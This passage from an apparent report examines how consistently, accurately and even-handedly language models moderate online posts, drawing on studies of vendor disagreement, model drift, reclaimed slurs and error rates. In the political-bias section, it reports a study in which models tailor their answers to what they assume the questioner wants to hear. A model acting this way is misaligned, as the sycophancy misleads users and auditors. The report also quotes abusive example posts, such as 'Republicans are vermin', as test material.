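Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee that the same post always gets the same decision. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different responses to one request in 1,000 runs. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that servers process requests in batches, and that the size of a batch, which varies with the load, can slightly change the results of the calculations. In principle, the decision on a borderline post could depend on how busy the server was. When the company used software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

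Repeatability is therefore achievable, and it would let someone reviewing an appeal rerun the original decision and see what the model did. But suppose the model gives REMOVE a probability of 51 percent for the bus post and 49 percent for the second passenger's version. At temperature zero it will always remove the first post and keep the second, so the two women still get arbitrarily different treatment for the same conduct.

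Temperature zero also removes the variation between runs that could show researchers whether the text strongly supports a label or the model has merely produced one of several plausible answers. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which used language models to label patterns of thinking in text, avoided temperature zero for this reason.

A model that gives the same answer every time may still not be applying the rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models the same texts under three rules, all at temperature zero. The rules covered offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and practical detail that would help someone do harm. A hateful rant with no instructions, for example, breaks the rule on intent but not the one on practical detail. When those two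 rules required different answers, the models often gave the same answer under both.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this failure. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a model judges three texts under two rules and never changes its answer for a text when the rule changes. It is right on two of the three texts under each rule, but right under both rules for only one text. The researchers produced their reference labels by having GPT-4.1 score features of the texts and converting the scores into answers, rather than having people label every text under every rule. These answers matched an existing set of labels 70 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the rule, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The test still measures the right thing, because a model that follows a rule should change its answer when the rule calls for a different one.

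### Small changes in wording

Users rarely post identical texts, so a fair system has to handle differences in phrasing as well as new words. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from different years and found that their performance varied significantly from year to year. A model may recognise an established insult but miss the newer one that replaces it.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In the Spotify experiment described earlier, changing a policy's punctuation altered some answers but barely affected accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports much larger effects in small, older models. It posed the decision as a multiple-choice question, then swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of ethical questions, Google's Gemma 2 wrongly flagged 26 percent of acceptable texts and missed 6 percent of unacceptable ones before the swap.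 Afterward it wrongly flagged 4 percent and missed 46 percent. No moderation policy could justify that difference. Rewording the instruction hardly affected Gemma 2 on this test, but on another test it reduced the share of acceptable texts that Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged from 97 to 49 percent.

Adding a definition to a prompt is different, because it should change some decisions. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) asked models that choose from a fixed list of answers whether each text was hate speech, first without a definition and then with the dataset's own definition. Adding the definition changed between 2.8 and 28 percent of a model's decisions. It significantly improved agreement with the human labels in eight of 28 comparisons, reduced agreement in eight and made no clear difference in the other 12.

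One small model in that experiment changed its answer on almost a fifth of the texts in a dataset, while its overall score moved by less than a point. A platform that tracked only the overall score would have missed these changes. Another model changed 21 percent of its answers, going from wrong to right on 7 percent of the texts and from right to wrong on 14 percent. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right under the definition, though, because human labellers do not always follow their own guidelines.

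Larger and newer models seem steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky and varied how much of Bluesky's policy the models received. Between 95 and 96 percent of a model's decisions stayed the same. But serious violations are rare, so even a small share of changed decisions can matter a great deal. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 unsafe. If 4 percent of the decisions on such a sample changed, 40 posts would be affected, more than the number judged unsafe. In the tests, fuller instructions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

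*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found a similar pattern on the related task of deciding when to step into an online discussion. The models' judgements stayed broadly consistent across five versions of the instructions, although some models were more sensitive to the changes than others. Platforms therefore need to test the model and prompt they plan to use.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

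Much of the current worry about arbitrary moderation goes back to *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* by Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024). They studied predictive multiplicity, which occurs when several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. To produce such models, they trained the same toxicity detector 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting point and the order of the training examples. They then discarded five versions that performed worse than a published detector of the same type.

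At least two of the remaining 35 models disagreed on 34 percent of the test texts. This figure tends to rise with the number of models, since a single dissenter is enough to make a text count. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3 percent of the texts. That figure is lower because the dissenters were typically only about 14 percent of the models on the contested texts. In a second experiment with a different detector, at least two models disagreed on 24 percent of the texts, and a random pair disagreed on 6.9 percent.

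Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who are equally good on average but decide some cases by flipping a coin. A company has no principled reason to prefer one random seed to another, yet its choice determines whose posts are removed. The rate of disagreement also varied with the group attacked. In the first experiment, models disagreed on about 35 percent of texts attacking LGBTQ people and 30 percent of those attacking women or men. In the second, they disagreed more than twice as often on racist texts as on those attacking women or men. They sometimes disagreed even when human labellers had been unanimous, so ambiguity in the texts cannot explain all of the disagreement.

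The paper calls its detectors large language models, but they were classifiers as this report uses the term, because they did not read a policy. Researchers had also designed some of the test texts to be difficult, and the original detector was right on only 58 percent of one dataset, so we cannot use the 34 percent figure to estimate how many ordinary posts would receive conflicting decisions.

The argument still applies to models that read a policy. A platform that uses one chooses a vendor, a version and a prompt rather than a random seed for training. If several options perform equally well in tests, the platform may choose among them by price or convenience, and some users will lose their posts because of that choice.

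### Seven systems, 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems to see how much difference the choice of vendor can make. Four were general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Two were specialised moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. The last was Google's Perspective API, an older classifier that is about to close.

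The researchers built about 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases. Most also ended with a call for hostility, exclusion or harm. Each group appeared in 7,668 hateful sentences, so differences in the scores could not come from what the sentences said about each group. The groups covered race, religion, disability, occupations, political views and interests such as animal rights, and their names included both neutral terms and slurs. The set also included about 319,000 positive and 60,000 neutral sentences to check for false alarms.

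Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is wide for a 0-to-1 scale. The next table shows the average and spread of the scores for several categories of group.

| Category of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
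|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Interest group | 0.500 | 0.311 |

The systems disagreed most over groups defined by education, interests and class, and agreed most on a few severe slurs. Average scores ranged from 0.588 to 0.970 for sentences about Christians and from 0.417 to 0.943 for sentences about "woke people".

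A score affects a user only when a system turns it into a decision, so Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each system began to call a sentence hate speech. They left out Perspective because it gave no yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's service appeared to use a threshold of about 0.40 for every group, and Mistral's about 0.63. The general-purpose models' thresholds varied. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds close to zero for some slurs, which means they called nearly every sentence containing them hate speech.

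These thresholds make the raw scores harder to compare. A score of 0.5 leads to a flag from OpenAI's service but not from Mistral's. Two systems' scores can therefore differ by more or less than their decisions do. Fasching and Lelkes also treat a wide range of scores within one system as a sign of inconsistency. But a system that separates mild hostility from calls for violence should produce a wide range, and one that gives everything 0.94 may be failing to tell them apart.

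The systems disagreed about positive sentences, which matters for the bus post. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with a slur for Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's scores reflected the slur, and OpenAI's reflected the friendly sentiment around it. Mistral's service also gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, where OpenAI's gave 0.03 or less. The researchers count these high scores as false positives, but a network that bans praise for hate groups would want those sentences flagged.

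This problem affects the whole comparison, because the researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech. They wanted to see each model's own idea of it. If a network's rule protects race but not hobbies, then an insult to Black people and an insult to animal rights activists are not like cases, and different scores for them are correct. The models would probably disagree less if they all received the same written policy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's policy, the models mostly agreed. Of the four samples, they agreed least on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where agreement was 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa.

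Template sentences also contain no sarcasm or coded language and come without earlier messages from a conversation. They have no particular author, so a model cannot take into account whether the author belongs to the group. They cannot show how often systems would disagree on real posts, since few people write "Some [group] are" followed by a stock insult. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its results less reliable. All seven systems are old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment shows that the choice of system can change what users may say, but it does not show how many posts that choice affects on any platform today. Fasching notes in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use.

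### Is disagreement harmless if a platform uses only one model?

Disagreement among the seven systems matters less to a platform's users if one model judges them all. Using a single model removes one source of unequal treatment within the platform, and different platforms are entitled to different standards.

But platforms replace their models. Meta, for example, has told its staff to move from Gemini to Muse Spark. If a platform reviews a million posts a day and its old and new models disagree on 2 percent of them, the switch would change 20,000 decisions a day. Without a comparison of the two models on the same posts, nobody outside Meta can know the actual rate. The European duty to announce significant changes to the terms may not help users when the model changes, because the text of the terms stays the same.

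A model can also change while its name stays the same. Dai and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. This second change involved only two articles, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar rise. After repeat runs on GPT-4.1, the researchers concluded that the change was probably not due to chance. OpenAI had announced neither change.

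Other tests have found similar shifts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Kath and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective, an older tool, also changed significantly over time in how it scored the same kind of material. But Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service stayed constant between public updates, and a platform that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can decide when to replace it.

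Relying on a single model also concentrates the harm from its errors. If the model misjudges a dialect or a reclaimed slur, it will rule against the same people every time, and if several platforms buy that model, those people will face the same mistake on all of them.

### How consistent are human moderators?

People also disagree with each other, and any criticism of language models has to allow for that. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.3 million actions by moderators in 24 Reddit communities over five years. It excludes everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the results describe people and older automation. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment or post.

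Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of all actions. Almost half of these involved a bot, and when a bot acted first in a dispute, it had nearly always removed something. Disputes between people alone made up about 7 percent of all actions. Neither figure is a true flip rate, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator looks at the case, and moderators are more likely to recheck doubtful decisions. Most of the communities dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so the figures may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

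In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, people and models judged the same Bluesky posts, which allows a closer comparison. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently and reached a kappa of 0.81. The models' agreement of 0.78 was measured on a harder set of posts and in a slightly different way, and they agreed more closely on the other sets. On this evidence, two good models with a detailed policy agree about as well as two careful people do. But these people were researchers, and professional moderators working quickly might agree less.

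The researchers then judged which decision was better for the posts on which two models disagreed. This time the kappa for their agreement with each other was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in just 40 percent of cases. Some of the models' inconsistency therefore comes from rules that people also interpret differently, and a better model would not remove it.

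When one of the Reddit moderators reversed another, the one who stepped in had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, which suggests that experienced members of the team were correcting newer ones. Language models were not an easy substitute for this review, because when Alipour and colleagues asked several to decide the same cases, the models matched the moderators' final decisions less often on disputed cases than on undisputed ones.

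## How often do they apply a rule correctly, and who bears the errors?

A model can decide similar cases alike and still get them all wrong. To count its errors, researchers need a correct answer for every post. They usually take these answers from people, so an error means that the model disagreed with whoever supplied them. Alipour and colleagues, for example, compared models with the final decisions of Reddit moderators.

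### Whose answer is the right one?

For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Majumdar and colleagues had two researchers label each Bluesky post and a third settle disagreements, which is more care than most studies take. They judged about 16 percent of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be safe. The researchers agreed with 94 percent of the service's nudity labels, but with only 67 percent of its "intolerant" labels and 51 percent of its "rude" ones. Software applies the nudity label, while Bluesky's moderators apply the other two.

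The moderators could answer that the researchers were wrong. Bluesky's definition of rudeness, quoted in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose". People will disagree about whether a sneer at a politician has a constructive purpose.

Some reference answers are odd. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten older datasets for *Towards Safer AI Moderation* and labelled every text safe or unsafe. The texts labelled unsafe include "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" and a report of tear gas at a protest. Meta's Llama Guard classified both as safe and was marked wrong. SafePhi, which the researchers had trained on other texts from the same ten datasets, classified the tear gas report as unsafe, which counted as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, SafePhi scored 0.89,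 compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard, but part of its lead may come from having learned the datasets' odd labels.

### Errors in a thousand posts

On Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.5, which received the full policy. Its published scores correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
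|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags** | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| **Model passes** | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| **Total** | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

> precision = 18 ÷ 33 = 55 percent
>
> recall = 18 ÷ 27 = 67 percent
>
> false-positive rate = 15 ÷ 973 = 1.5 percent

Recall matters most to people who want abuse removed. The false-positive rate is the risk that an innocent post runs, and here it looks small. But safe posts outnumber unsafe ones by 36 to one, so even a small rate produces nearly as many wrongful flags as rightful ones. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is low if either of them is low:

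> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.60

The mix of posts in a test can change these scores more than the choice of model does. If half of the 1,000 posts had been unsafe, a model with the same recall and false-positive rate would have had a precision of about 98 percent. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were unsafe. Many published accuracy figures come from balanced or mostly harmful test sets, so a platform that relied on them would greatly underestimate its wrongful removals.

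Random samples contain so few violations that they give imprecise estimates of recall. In a sample with 27 unsafe posts, a measured recall of 67 percent is compatible with a true recall of about 48 to 81 percent.

### Language models against classifiers

The newest broad comparison is *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* by Mazzoni and Failla (2026). It mainly tests Jev and Laya, which are closely related to LLMs. They read a policy and a post in ordinary language, but they choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability instead of writing text. The researchers compare their results with those of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose LLM, and Detoxify, a family of conventional toxicity classifiers.

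The hardest test used Reddit's community rules. The comments came in pairs from the same discussion, and one comment in each pair had broken a named rule. For each comment, the model had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. A system that always answered "none" would be right half the time.

| System | Exactly right (%) | Names the right rule for a violation (%) | Clears a compliant comment (%) |
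|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no rule broken" | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2, comment without its thread | 55.0 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Jev, rules and similar past cases | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Jev, similar past cases only | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.2 improved to 57.7 percent with the best choice of surrounding context, still a modest gain over doing nothing. It also flagged about three in ten of the comments that the dataset treats as compliant. Some of those flags may be correct, since the dataset counts a comment as compliant if it followed the particular rule broken by the comment it was paired with. Even so, no moderation team could let a system with these scores remove comments on its own.

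On a second test, built from 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies, Jev recognised 98 percent of the violations but gave the exact answer in only 29 percent of cases. Adding five similar past decisions to the prompt raised the share of exact answers to 52 percent. A notice from such a system would often cite the wrong clause, so the user would prepare an appeal against the wrong charge.

Conventional classifiers did well when the task was only to recognise offensive language. On about 14,000 tweets, the best version of Detoxify classified 81 percent correctly and Jev 74 percent, though their F1 scores were almost identical. On another dataset, Jev had the higher F1 score, 0.66 to 0.57. Neither test supplied a written policy, so neither measured the main advantage of a model that can read one.

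That advantage does appear in the Bluesky experiment, where every general-purpose model received the platform's policy. The next table gives the results for the random sample.

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 55 | 67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, downloadable) | 42 | 67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, downloadable) | 44 | 62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 (Meta, downloadable) | 30 | 83 | 0.44 |
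| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 31 | 58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy | 16 | 50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 9 | 42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's own moderation service | 100 | 12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's service, which combines software and staff, made no wrongful flags in this sample but missed nearly all the unsafe posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* reports a recall of 22 percent, but a random sample contains so few unsafe posts that a handful of cases could explain the difference. The language models found several times as many violations but also raised many more false alarms. Measured by F1, that is a large improvement. A network that considers wrongful removals worse than missed insults could reasonably disagree, or could use the models only to choose posts for human review.

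Llama Guard, which Meta trained for moderation, did worse than Llama 4, the general model it is based on. Using its own categories, Llama Guard flagged 15 percent of a separate set of posts that the researchers judged safe, all from news organisations, universities and other verified bodies. Using Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for Llama 4. Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.6 flagged none of those posts.

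Past decisions helped less here than they helped Jev. When Gemma 4 received typical examples of each violation instead of the detailed policy, its recall rose to 92 percent but its precision fell to 31 percent. The models did worst with the examples most similar to the post under review, because they then flagged far too much. The mix of examples probably caused this over-flagging, since the prompt included ten for each harmful label but only ten safe posts in total.

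Models still struggle with exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) broke public platform policies into 93 rules and 92 relations between them, such as one rule limiting another, and tested models on 2,166 cases that combined images and text. The models could often find the relevant evidence but had trouble working out how the rules fitted together, whether the evidence was sufficient, and how the answer should change when they received missing context. A model has to understand how rules fit together to judge the bus post, because the exemption for quotation limits the ban on slurs, and it has to revise its answer correctly when an appeal adds context.

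### Language models against human moderators

Early results with Reddit's rules were mixed. *Watch Your Language* (2023) gave models the rules of 95 communities and asked them to judge comments that moderators had removed or left up. According to a summary by Chou and colleagues, the commercial models performed about as well as human moderators. Around the same time, Kolla and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 passed 92 percent of acceptable posts but caught only 43 percent of violations.

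Chou and colleagues then ran their own test of seven newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three downloadable models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. They used English text posts from Bluesky and a one-sentence definition of each label. They compared three human judges on rudeness, counting Bluesky's moderators as one judge and two of the researchers as the others. Any two of these judges agreed on 83 to 92 percent of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91 percent. For this rule, replacing a person with a model would change the outcome about as often as choosing a different person.

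The models were also strict about rudeness. On posts where all three human judges agreed, the models caught 95 to 98 percent of the rude ones but also flagged 4 to 9 percent of the acceptable ones. If one post in a hundred is rude, a model that wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag about five people who broke no rule for every one who did. On intolerance and threats, the models almost never flagged an acceptable post, but most of them missed substantially more violations. GPT-5's rudeness results include 136 prompts that Microsoft's content filter blocked, each of which the researchers counted as a "yes".

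A company's internal test supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an LLM that labels samples of posts to estimate how much harmful content a platform carries. Judged against policy specialists' answers, the LLM's accuracy was within about 3.2 percent of ordinary human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 was within 0.5 percent of theirs. This is a favourable setting because wrongly flagged posts and missed violations can cancel out in an estimate, but a missed violation elsewhere does not help a user whose post is wrongly removed.

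### What does Meta's 13 percent mean?

Meta goes further and says its models are better than people. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said in July that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*). A November statement quoted by Harrison Dupré attributes the same figures to "more advanced AI systems". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* identifies these systems as language models, and heise online describes the figures as averages from internal tests. Roberts also said that older tools had imposed all five disputed bans that the New York Times raised, so those cases are not evidence against the new models.

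Suppose human reviewers take down 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. If a model takes down the same number with 13 percent fewer mistakes, 87 are wrong. But if "13 percent fewer" describes the rate of error and the model acts twice as often, the total goes up:

> 1,000 removals × 8.7 percent = 87 wrongful removals
>
> 2,000 removals × 8.7 percent = 174 wrongful removals

Meta's second figure already implies some extra removals. The human reviewers in this example removed 900 real violations, so a model that found 10 percent more would remove 990. At an error rate of 8.7 percent, it would make about 1,084 removals in total, 94 of them wrong. A 13 percent lower error rate would therefore reduce the number of people with a wrongful removal by only 6 percent.

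A doubling of removals is also plausible. Meta says that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. In that case, wrongful removals would fall despite the higher volume, since 2,000 removals at a 4 percent error rate give 80 wrongful ones. The average gain across all policy areas was 13 percent, so in some other areas the gain may have been much smaller, or the models may have done worse than people.

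To judge the claim, an outsider would need several facts that Meta's statements and its pages on the new systems leave out:

- whether a "mistake" is a wrongful removal, a missed violation or either;
- the human error rate from which the 13 percent is measured;
- how many posts the tests covered, and how Meta chose them;
- the results for each policy area, language and group of users;
- who supplied the correct answers, and whether the human reviewers had the same time and information as the models;
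- how many more actions the models take in everyday use.

Meta publishes some error rates. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* summarises a quarterly report that put the precision of enforcement above 90 percent on Facebook, with at least 36.5 million wrongful actions, and above 87 percent on Instagram, with at least 16.2 million. These figures cover all enforcement, without separating language models from older tools or people. At this scale, a change of a few percentage points in either the error rate or the volume affects millions of posts.

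### Reclaimed slurs

Huang warned that errors can fall mostly on one group even when the average error rate is low. If a model flags 10 percent of the innocent posts from a community that writes 5 percent of a network's posts, and 1 percent of everyone else's innocent posts, the overall rate is only 1.45 percent. Audits therefore look at the kinds of speech that models are most likely to misclassify.

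In their November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur derogatorily or reclaimed it to express pride or fellowship. Chance and Chang treated the majority judgment as correct, and about 59 percent of the posts counted as reclaimed.

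Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems alongside the general-purpose models they came from. Agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, which is worse than chance, and the best scored 0.04. WildGuard labeled every reclaimed use as harmful.

Training for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than the general model Gemma 2, GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service, and Llama 3 and Llama Guard performed about equally. A platform's choice of product may therefore determine whether it silences these speakers, much as the choice of model changed the scores for different target groups in Fasching and Lelkes's template experiment.

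The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma gained the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but the definitions mostly made it more lenient with both kinds of post. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform could get a similar effect by raising its threshold for removal, and either change would leave more real abuse up. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service, both with definitions, were right more often than a system that called every post reclaimed.

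The community members answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which a platform seldom knows. The same words from an outsider could be abuse, so no person or model could judge every case correctly from the text alone. Several of the systems also could not label text "derogatory" directly, so the researchers had to treat a general warning of harm as that label. The models are old and some are small, so a current model might do much better. But it would still need information about the author from the platform, which would have to collect or guess users' race and sexuality.

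### Counter-speech, sarcasm and dialect

The bus post is counter-speech, which repeats or describes abuse to oppose it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They too often flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and ordinary content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

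Both kinds of error fall on the same people. A gay user may lose a post that condemns an insult and then have to read a coded insult that the service let through. A stricter threshold would block more of the abuse but also remove more of the counter-speech. The services that Hartmann and colleagues tested return scores for the vendor's own categories, so their results do not show how well a current LLM would apply a written exemption for posts that condemn insults. A prompt with that exemption would at least instruct the model to treat such posts differently from the insults themselves.

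Sarcasm is hard to filter because no particular word marks it. One text in the collection by Machlovi and colleagues praises a woman's parallel parking and adds that this is "a first for me". Human labellers called it sexist and OpenAI's service flagged it, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did not. Meta says that its language models handle satire and changing slang better than its older classifiers did. The claim is plausible but comes without published scores. Majumdar and colleagues note that their test leaves out the conversation around each post, which can determine whether a reply is friendly teasing or an insult.

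Most of the evidence on dialect concerns classifiers. Chance and Chang cite a series of studies in which classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. Mazzoni and Failla trace such results to bias in the human labels. An LLM given a written policy does not learn the rule from those labels, but it may have absorbed similar associations from other training data. If researchers score LLMs against the same labels, a model that shares the labellers' bias will look more accurate than one that does not.

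### Does covering a language mean moderating it well?

The 98 percent in Meta's claim about language coverage is a share of the people online. The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board misstated this as "98% of the languages spoken by people online" (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*), which would be a far larger achievement. Most internet users speak one of a limited number of widely spoken languages, so a system could cover 98 percent of people online and still leave out thousands of smaller languages. The remaining 2 percent would be more than 100 million people.

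Neither version measures accuracy, because a model can return a verdict on a post in almost any language, whether or not the verdict is correct. Meta also says that the systems adapt to regional code words and cultural nuance, but its announcements include no precision, recall or false-positive rate for any language. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should publish such a breakdown by language. The Meta employees who complained to the Guardian about nuance outside English gave no measurements either, but they see the errors themselves.

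Chou and colleagues tested only English, and the tweet dataset used to compare Jev and Detoxify is also limited to English. Good scores on these independent tests don't show that a model can moderate posts in Swahili or Tamil, where it has usually been trained on less text and may recognize fewer of the local insults.

To measure a model's accuracy in a smaller language, fluent people who know the rules and the local politics have to determine the correct answers. Meta is reducing its use of the outside firms that employ many such reviewers. If it keeps too few reviewers, it won't be able to measure how often its models are wrong in the languages where errors are hardest for staff at headquarters to notice.

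## Are they politically even-handed?

People who call a moderator politically biased may be complaining about its opinions, its treatment of posts or its results. A model expresses opinions when it answers questions such as whether taxes are too high. It treats posts unequally if it removes an attack on one party but keeps the same attack on the other. Its results are unequal if one side loses more posts, which can happen even when the model applies a rule identically to both sides, if that side breaks the rule more often. Only unequal treatment necessarily violates the principle that like cases should get like decisions.

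### Why opinions and results can mislead

Researchers often measure a model's opinions with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, phrasing and answer order. The larger models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions shifted with the language and wording of the test. The smallest Gemma model engaged least with the questions. Its answers were close to random and averaged out near the centre, so a platform could mistake it for a politically moderate model.

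The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the answer the questioner wanted to hear. When they knew nothing about the questioner, they named Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a self-described progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a conservative Republican. Some of the apparent left-wing leaning may therefore come from tailoring answers to a questioner the model assumes is liberal.

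A count of removals can mislead in a different way. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic content in 18.9 percent of left-leaning posts, 21.4 percent of right-leaning posts and 4.0 percent of neutral ones. Suppose a network bans all such content and its model catches 80 percent of it on both sides:

> 100,000 left-leaning posts × 18.9 percent × 80 percent = 15,120 removals
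>
> 100,000 right-leaning posts × 21.4 percent × 80 percent = 17,120 removals

A model that treated both sides alike would still remove 13 percent more posts from the right. The gap depends on the subject, since left-leaning posts were more intensely toxic on the economy, health care and guns. It also depends on what the platform moderates. *F\*\*\* You Biden* (2026) found that Republicans' posts on X were more toxic than Democrats', but that Democrats' posts attracted more toxic replies.

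These base rates do not settle the matter, because they depend on how researchers score toxicity. If the scoring software overestimates the toxicity of one side's vocabulary, that side will appear to behave worse than it does.

### Swapping the party

A matched pair avoids this problem. Suppose the network bans posts that call people subhuman for their politics, and a tester writes two posts:

> Republicans are vermin. We should run every one of them out of this town.

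> Democrats are vermin. We should run every one of them out of this town.

Both posts break the rule and only the party differs, so the model should remove both. A single pair proves little, since a borderline post can get different decisions on two identical runs. The tester therefore needs many pairs. An invented test with 1,000 of them might turn out like this:

| | Attack on Democrats removed | Attack on Democrats kept | Total |
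|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on Republicans removed** | 700 | 45 | 745 |
| **Attack on Republicans kept** | 15 | 240 | 255 |
| **Total** | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

> treatment gap = (45 − 15) ÷ 1,000 = 3 percentage points

The model made the same decision on both posts in 940 pairs. If the party made no difference, the other 60 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The tester should also try pairs that break no rule, such as the same complaint about each party's tax plans, because a model could be fair about abuse but too strict with one side's ordinary arguments.

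Some swaps do not produce a fair pair. "Libtard" contains part of a slur against disabled people, while "MAGAt" is a play on "maggot", so a rule on slurs could treat them differently without favouring either party.

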